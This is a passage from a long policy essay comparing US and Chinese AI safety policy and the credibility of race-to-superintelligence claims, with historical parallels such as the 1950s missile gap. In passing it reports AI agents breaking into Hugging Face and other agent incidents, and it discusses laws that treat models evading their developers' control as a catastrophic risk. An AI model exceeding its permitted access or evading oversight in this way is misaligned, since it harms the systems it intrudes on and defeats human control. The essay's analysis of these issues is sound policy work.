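The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration. In Seoul in 2024, it signed the statement on thresholds for severe risks, which China did not sign. An observer in Beijing at the end of that year could reasonably have concluded that the US government was at least as worried about AI risk as China's was.

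Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Linklaters, a law firm, reads this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 countries signed, including China. The refusal is weaker evidence than the speech that the administration gave AI risk little weight, because the statement was mostly about inclusion and sustainability, and Britain complained that it dealt too little with national security.

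Vance gave a more revealing answer in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This was a conditional refusal that did not dismiss the danger, and Americans often take the same answer from Beijing for indifference.

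### What the new administration kept

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is best known for seeking to cut regulation, but parts of it would have fitted in Biden's order. It says the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It tells the Commerce Department's testing centre to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for those risks. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and proposes research on interpreting and controlling them. Unlike China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the plan does not describe a scenario in which AI escapes human control.

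That testing centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, the centre's voluntary agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the centre made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. A Chinese reader can learn something about the administration's politics from the new name, but very little about whether anyone checks the models.

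In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This recommendation could also alarm Beijing, but the commission only advises Congress, which has not set up the programme. A Chinese official who cited the recommendation as American policy would be making the same mistake as the headline writers who referred to Gao Wen as "Chinese Leaders".

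### Chips

Export controls are the most expensive part of American policy towards Chinese AI, since they cost American companies sales. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump's record is less consistent. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it allowed them again. That December he agreed to allow sales of the far more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue.

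These sales are hard to reconcile with the dominance doctrine. A president who believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would rule the world would not sell a lagging rival the equipment it lacked. So the loosening is evidence against the idea, common in China, that Washington is doing everything it can to win a race to superintelligence. It suggests that the government often treats AI as an export industry.

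Congress is more hostile to the sales. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December where members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

The chip export controls also give a reader in Beijing reason to doubt American motives. Two successive administrations have justified them as a way to limit China's military use of AI and preserve the American lead, and neither has offered to relax them in exchange for Chinese safety measures. The United States let H20 and H200 sales resume for trade reasons.

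### Federal rules in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. In the opening section, he credits American success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

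The executive order's drafting history shows how much the lead over China mattered. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it. According to 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

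This is the clearest case in the American record of someone weakening a particular safety measure because of China. But the measure was voluntary even in its final form, so it is hard to see how it could have made America lose its lead.

The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). So Washington can restrict a frontier model within days. The order restricted who could use the models, and Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, likewise worries mainly about what hostile people will do with AI.

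By August the government had a framework for vetting models but would not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, American practice is stricter than Trump's order, but the secrecy makes the policy hard to judge, and a Chinese official has no way to confirm this.

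On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

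Four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made a similar promise in July 2023, when they told Biden's White House that they would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. They had to make the promise again three years later, which suggests that the first one did not bind them very tightly.

The new accord now has an overseer and some deadlines. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It first told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December it agreed with the companies that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set control standards and establish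 board reviews in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. Until somebody does, an auditor could approve a company's controls without considering loss of control.

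| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach catastrophic risk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Binding duty to report | Yes, including evasion of human control | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Policy for agencies | Partly: weapons and cyberattacks | Current |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | State law | Yes, explicitly | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Voluntary for companies | Partly: cyberattacks | Current |
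| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Not yet defined | First deadline 31 December |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | None yet | Yes | Before Congress |

### Congress and the states

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly blamed Trump's opposition to regulation. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), an article from the news service News From The States, reported that just before the November elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing Congress concerned electricity bills.

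Members of Congress have now proposed three stronger bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow CAISI to impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". No official Chinese text proposes a similar power to limit capability growth.

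But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, its main provisions would begin in January 2029, the month a new president takes office. A president who disliked them could try to have them repealed before they were ever used.

The states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, for instance by evading its developer's control. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's enforcement of the law will matter well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. In September the legislators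 behind the three laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which described the summer's incidents with AI agents as a "warning shot".

Unlike China, the United States has a binding law that names loss of control, but it is a California state law, and California cannot sign a treaty with China. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, however, so a Chinese official who looks only at federal policy will underestimate the rules these companies face.

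### What the laboratories say and release

The strongest warnings in the AI industry have come from American laboratories. The heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of these laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

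More than 1,100 people signed the statement on the first day, and Willison (2026) later saw a count of 1,324. The signatories included senior executives, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that evening, it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic (47%), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some feared consequences at work. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

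Chinese laboratories have produced nothing similar. The statement still commits its signatories to fairly little, though, because it asks for the ability to slow down and does not ask anyone to do so now. The signatories also cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company or country would slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wanted to slow the race down, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A Chinese reader could take this as an admission or as an excuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman, who had paused training after the break-in, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September.

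In its June report on AI that builds itself, Anthropic said its engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. The length of the tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. If that continued through two years of treaty negotiations, the tasks would become 64 times as long. Anthropic also warned that rare faults in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors".

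Goldstein, who thinks the warning is right, noticed that Anthropic's analysis of how to manage this never uses the word "China". *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published the same month, refers to China by implication. It proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept. So in the same month that Anthropic said a pause would need laboratories in several countries, its chief executive proposed denying chips to the country with the most important foreign laboratories.

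The releases are the other reason for doubt. Goldstein puts the average interval between new models at four months, and the Fudan researchers pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after its warning. The warning may still have been sincere, since Anthropic says that careless competitors would set the pace if it stopped alone. But a company that cared only about sales would also have released Fable 5, so a Chinese observer cannot tell from the release whether Anthropic was sincere. The six-week delay to training this autumn is better evidence of sincerity, because it slowed the company down.

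Political spending is another costly signal, and American AI executives have backed both sides of the debate over regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for a proposal that would require outside tests of AI models, including his own company's, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block models that failed. Because the rules would also bind his competitors, his company would be giving up less than it appears.

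### What the American public wants

The American public seems more worried than its government. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll in early December that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Rugaber and colleagues report grassroots opposition to data centres in both parties, and Amodei wrote in June of a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated.

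Anger about data centres is weak evidence that people fear a catastrophe. Amodei himself sees the anger as largely an outlet for economic anxieties, and someone may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without having thought about losing control of AI. The poll is more relevant, but voters may want a slowdown mainly to protect their jobs.

A voter could also support a slowdown in general but oppose America slowing down alone. The argument for racing is about the second case, in which China keeps going.

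Americans can at least act on these opinions. Hashim and colleagues expect far more scrutiny of the industry when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The two parties are already publishing competing accounts of how they would address these worries in 2028. A Chinese official should therefore treat current American policy as less settled than it sounds.

### Promises that end with a presidency

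Americans who doubt China's word usually fear secret cheating. Chinese officials have a different reason to doubt America's word. The United States often leaves agreements openly, and often does so when the president changes.

The Iran nuclear agreement is the most relevant example for Beijing, which had also joined it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left it under Trump and rejoined under Biden, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

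Senate ratification has not stopped presidents from withdrawing from arms control treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and President George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice it required. Thirty-two members of Congress sued, and a judge dismissed the case. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic's June report cites as an example of successful verification, ended in 2019 when Trump withdrew. The United States had a serious reason to leave, since its NATO allies agreed that Russia was violating the treaty. Trump also objected that China had never been bound by it.

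The record on AI is short and follows the same pattern. Biden's order on frontier models lasted less than 15 months. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded his rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, days before it was due to take effect. The United States has also changed technology rules in the middle of diplomacy with China. On 29 September 2025, ten days after Trump and Xi spoke by telephone, the Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded with controls on rare earths, and both governments suspended these measures that November.

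America has kept some costly promises across several presidencies. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, under the fifth president to hold office since ratification. The work was 11 years late, but inspectors watched it and no president tried to abandon it. The convention had support in both parties and covered weapons the army no longer wanted, advantages that an agreement on frontier AI would not have at present.

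If America and China both paused the training of larger models, open withdrawal would be less dangerous to the other country than secret cheating. If America announced that it was leaving, China could resume training the same day, having lost only the time that America had also lost. Secret cheating would give the cheater a lead before anybody noticed. However, America has many more chips and would pull ahead faster once both resumed. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for a long notice period, and for some of the American obligations to be in a statute, which a president cannot cancel alone.

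### Which claims a Chinese official could fairly make

The claim that a rival does not believe in AI risk fits some powerful Americans but not the country as a whole. In September, Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. That same month he signed an accord alongside Amodei, who told reporters that day that the technology had "very real risks". Federal documents since 2025 treat AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks as real risks. They contain much less about AI escaping human control, which Xi has addressed more directly than Trump's orders do.

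The claim about priorities is the strongest of the four. Trump put the lead over China ahead of a voluntary testing scheme, and the June order names "global AI dominance" as an aim. Chinese officials say they give development and safety equal weight, though their targets for AI adoption suggest they also put development first.

The claim that a government refuses to cooperate on AI risk is as unproven about Washington as about Beijing. The administration has rejected one form of cooperation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that America would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That rules out the kind of institution China says it wants, but not a direct agreement between the two governments. Neither has offered the other a joint limit on AI capabilities that both could check.

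Critics can fairly say that an American promise may not outlast the president who makes it. Most of these withdrawals were legal, so it goes too far to say that America breaks its agreements, but their legality will do little to reassure a Chinese planner who needs a commitment to last ten years.

### Where the two records differ

Because Americans argue in public, a hostile reader can find a quotation to support almost any charge against them. Chinese officials seldom contradict one another openly, so an American looking for reckless remarks will find fewer, but that is weak evidence of how many officials hold reckless views. Comparing the worst quotations from each side would make Washington look more careless than it is.

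American courts and states also limit what a president can do. Trump could cancel Biden's order with a signature, but he has to persuade judges before he can remove California's law. A Chinese company or province that disagreed with Xi about AI would have no such protection. These limits make it harder for a president to abolish American AI safeguards, but also harder to keep a commitment to another country, because Washington cannot order every company and state to comply.

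Beijing can fairly complain that the published tests are lopsided. In late 2024 the American and British safety institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has since published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, but Trump's June order makes measurements of frontier models' hacking ability classified. American companies still publish far more about their own models than Chinese companies do, so a Chinese official can learn a good deal about Claude, mostly from Anthropic. Independent groups such as METR also examine some American models.

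American policy changed in a single day in January 2025 and may do so again in January 2029, in either direction. China has no comparable elections. Xi has led the Party since 2012, and TC260 has expanded its safety framework twice without reversing it. But Xi could change China's policy on his own, and foreigners might not hear about it until much later.

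## Honest error, motivated belief or deliberate misstatement

An American who says that China's leaders see no danger in AI is wrong, since Xi and his premier have both warned about losing control of it. But the error alone doesn't show whether the speaker never saw the warnings, had reasons to discount them, or knew about them and deliberately said the opposite. The same goes for a Chinese official who says that every American warning is a trick to hold China back.

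### Three ways of being wrong about a rival

An *honest error* is a false belief that comes from limited or misread information. Information about China is limited, since outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions and few Chinese engineers speak publicly about risk. A common misreading is to assume that the other side thinks as we do, which intelligence analysts call *mirror-imaging*.

Translation makes mirror-imaging easier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's current Five-Year Plan proposes to "explore development paths" for it. An American who has read a lot about superintelligence may take this as a plan to build machines that outthink humanity, while a Chinese planner may mean one model that can serve both a hospital and a factory.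 Mirror-imaging can also make people too trusting if they fear losing control of AI and assume that every well-informed person does too.

A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds sincerely but accepted too easily because it suits them. Suppose an investor in American AI companies hears that China is racing and asks for no further evidence. The investor then hears that China is writing safety rules and asks whether anyone enforces them. That is a good question, but the investor should have questioned the first report as closely.

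*Strategic misrepresentation* means knowingly misstating one's own or a rival's beliefs or situation to gain an advantage. Many speakers probably neither know nor care whether their claim about China is true, as long as it persuades people, so they fall between motivated belief and misrepresentation.

### What a speaker gains by overstating a rival's indifference

People who want to do something dangerous normally have to show that it is safe enough. If they say a rival will do it anyway, the people asking for caution have to show instead that the rival would hold back too. They can rarely show this from outside, so the dangerous work continues. If it ends in disaster, its supporters can blame the rival for forcing the pace. In negotiations, a government that calls the other side indifferent can demand proof of good faith before offering anything itself. Chinese officials gain the same advantage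 when they call American fears a pretence.

A small exaggeration can reverse a policy. In the earlier worked example, a country with K at 1,000 should race only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will. An official who puts the chance at 70% would choose caution, but a lobbyist who raised that estimate by 12 points would reverse the decision without making any claim about whether the technology is safe.

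Officials can protect themselves by asking how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is secretly running a crash programme to build AGI, and a company that wants public money reports that it is. If the company would report a programme 90 times out of 100 when one existed and 60 times out of 100 when none did, the official's estimate should rise only to 27%. If the report came from someone who was just as likely to report a real programme but had nothing to gain, and who would raise a false alarm only 10 times out of 100, the estimate should rise to 69%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much a speaker's interest can weaken a warning without making it worthless.

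In 2017, Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to New Yorker reporting summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. When the officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." American intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

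The official may be right, but the reported facts also fit a man repeating a rumour he believed. In July of that year, China published its plan to lead the world in AI, which could easily have started such a rumour. A careful speaker would at least have told the officials how little evidence he had for the claim.

### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric. In a later book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he compares what Americans say about a race to superintelligence with what the Chinese government and Chinese companies say and do. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many of the story's promoters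 stand to benefit from it through investments, looser regulation and influence.

In passages that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point let whoever is ahead keep that advantage indefinitely. He also worries that people who expect superintelligence and people who consider it a fantasy will support some of the same policies, one group to win everything and the other to stay competitive. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

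He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the case about China more fully in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. An adviser who doubts that AGI is coming soon has little reason to race towards it, but also little reason to fear losing control of it. Their evidence that China isn't racing therefore also supports Americans who say that Beijing isn't worried about the danger.

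In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh published a longer study with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, *When the chips are down*, which traces how technology companies and their allies had used the claim about China and which policies they used it to support. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the study and describes that history in stages.

Defence contractors used the claim early. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. People have since used the claim to argue for opposite policies on chip exports. Under President Biden, a different group of technology leaders, foundations and think tanks used it to support restrictions. Under President Trump, investors and companies close to the White House used it to support wider exports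 and looser regulation.

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

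This kind of study can establish who made the claim, when, and what they wanted, but not what they believed, because a sincere person and an opportunist would have made the same speeches. A financial interest doesn't settle the matter either, since it may have come after the belief. After Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay on the race to superintelligence, he started a hedge fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to keep promoting the race, but someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would make the same investments, and would lose a lot of money if he was wrong.

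Studies that focus on technology companies also tend to find them important. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, gives more weight to governments and policy pundits, who treat AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. On this account, the companies made use of a worry that officials already had.

Funding doesn't reliably predict the researchers' conclusions either. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded RAND and CSET, two of the research centres that Liu lists as shaping Biden's chip policy, so it has supported people on both sides of this question. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, writes that race rhetoric is being "more deliberately wielded" for the companies' benefit.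 That goes further than the evidence, which shows a clear pattern of lobbying but leaves the intention to be inferred.

### How whole countries come to exaggerate

The political scientist Jack Snyder offered an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's private thoughts. In *Myths of Empire* (1991) he asked why great powers, including Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, pursued aggressive policies that harmed them. He attributed this mostly to domestic politics. A few groups, such as a navy or an arms industry, gain a great deal from an aggressive policy, while everyone else bears a small share of the burden. Those groups also know more about the foreign threat than the public does, so they can shape what the public hears.

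These groups are usually too weak to win alone, so they trade favours. In Germany before the First World War, industrialists got a fleet and landowners got tariffs on grain. Such a package needs a public justification, and politicians can point to a foreign threat. After some years, the politicians who inherit this justification believe it, so what began as misrepresentation can become honest error. This is one reason why asking whether "Washington" is sincere rarely gets a clear answer.

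Snyder also described recurring myths, including one in which the enemy is terrifying if left alone but will back down if confronted. Aschenbrenner's case for racing has this form. He warned that the free world's survival was at stake, but expected China to accept an American deal once it was clear that America would win.

Rendall and colleagues think that the AI industry resembles Snyder's cases, and in two respects it does. Only the companies have seen their unreleased models, so the public depends on them to learn how close the contest is. The industry also uses the slogan about China to argue for data centres, defence contracts, copyright exemptions and lighter regulation all at once. The resemblance is weaker in that the industry's members disagree about the most important policy. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop it. Snyder thought democracies were better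 than most systems at exposing such myths, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws suggests that the slogan doesn't always work.

### Telling the three apart

Three questions help to separate the kinds of error. They work best together, since a speaker can pass any one of them by luck.

| | Honest error | Motivated belief | Strategic misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
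| Does the claim change with evidence? | Yes | Slowly, when the evidence is unwelcome | Only when the claim stops being useful |
| Do private and public statements agree? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the speaker act as if it were true? | Yes | Mostly, unless it is expensive | Only where it pays |

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive. He said Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". By June 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent was saying that China was "trailing substantially" and that America had to keep its lead, in a clip that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played. A month earlier the Commerce Department had put DeepSeek's best model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race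 against China* (2026). The administration had concluded that America must keep racing both when it called the race close and when it claimed a large lead.

That is suspicious but not damning, because a country can sensibly want to protect a lead of any size. Asking the speaker what evidence would change the conclusion is more revealing. Liu's answer for the sceptics is that a serious state effort to build AGI would have to concentrate the country's computing power, which the Chinese government has not done. Anyone who claims that China is racing should be able to name an equally definite sign that it isn't.

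Sometimes the industry's claims conflict. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Gupta presented China as an example of too much regulation, while other witnesses presented it as the rival that would win if America regulated. Both could be right if Gupta meant censorship and the others meant safety testing. But a senator who hears both arguments used against new rules has good reason to think that some of the witnesses chose their conclusion first.

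Private statements are harder to find. In January 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described its reporters' private conversations with senior Biden officials. In public the officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private everything "came back to China". If China had been a pretext, they should have talked about it less in private than in public. This suggests they were sincere, though officials briefing journalists still expect to influence what gets printed.

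The leaders of the AI companies worried about other rivals before they worried about China. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was probably impossible to stop, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The later argument about China has the same structure, with China in place of Google. Altman wrote the email two years before China announced its AI ambitions, so it doesn't show that his fear of China is insincere, but it does show that the reasoning can appeal to someone who isn't thinking about China.

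Comparing public and private statements can also reveal inconsistency on China's side. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. In 2024 American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland to discuss AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

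This is some of the best evidence for the claim that China's leaders didn't believe in the danger, at least in 2024. But a closed meeting with a rival government is still a negotiation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A diplomat who expects a trap will play down the danger that the proposal is supposed to address, whatever his government thinks. Beijing's orders to its own officials are a better test, and since April 2025 they have become more explicit about the risks.

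### Racing while selling chips

Conduct is the most useful test of sincerity, because lobbyists and officials can't easily hide what they support. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with the tagline "Winning the Race", in the same month that it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the sales angered many of Washington's national security experts.

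The sales make little sense in a race to superintelligence but can make sense in a race to spread American technology. David Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

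The chip sales suggest that Sacks and Krishnan believe in a milder contest over markets, so the sales don't prove that they are lying about China. But a contest over markets can't justify the safety risks that a contest for world domination might. Someone who supports selling China chips because AGI is far away can't consistently refuse to test frontier models on the grounds that China is about to reach AGI. A speaker who makes both arguments is choosing whichever account of the race suits the policy. Nvidia's sincerity is harder to assess, because the company would make the same argument whether or not it believed it.

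People who want to keep the chips from China pass this test more easily. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, cited the competition and opposed selling China Nvidia's best chips. Anthropic has done the same, but this is weak evidence of sincerity because Nvidia bears the cost and Anthropic's Chinese competitors are hurt. Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop serving Chinese-owned companies is better evidence, because it said the policy would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A writer for NonZero Newsletter judged Amodei's hawkishness "more genuinely ideological, and less opportunistic" than Altman's, and the lost revenue supports that view of Amodei. Sincere hawks can still be mistaken about China.

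### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Over the next four years many Americans became convinced that the Soviets were far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The estimates of Soviet missiles were very different from the eventual count.

| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs |
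|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National intelligence estimate | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | National intelligence estimate | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | National intelligence estimate | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | National intelligence estimate, after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| 1961 | Actual number in service | About 4 |

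All three kinds of error contributed. The analysts of 1958 had few photographs of Soviet territory, and they estimated what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made the effort. That was reasonable to estimate, but many politicians took it as a forecast of what the Soviets would do. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Moscow built only a handful of launchers for it and waited for a better missile.

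Self-interest also affected estimates of Soviet missiles. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had about 120 launchers, while Army and Navy intelligence thought they had only a few. All three had seen much the same evidence, but the Air Force stood to get more missiles if the missile gap was real. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, predicted in 1959 that the Soviets would have 3,000 ICBMs within three years. One of his informants worked for Convair, which built America's Atlas missile. The senator and his informant may both have believed what they said.

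The clearest deliberate misstatement was the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which was meant to make America think he was stronger than he was. President Eisenhower doubted that America had fallen behind, partly because of secret flights by U-2 spy planes, but he would not reveal the flights to win the argument. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. That October a senior official announced that America was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

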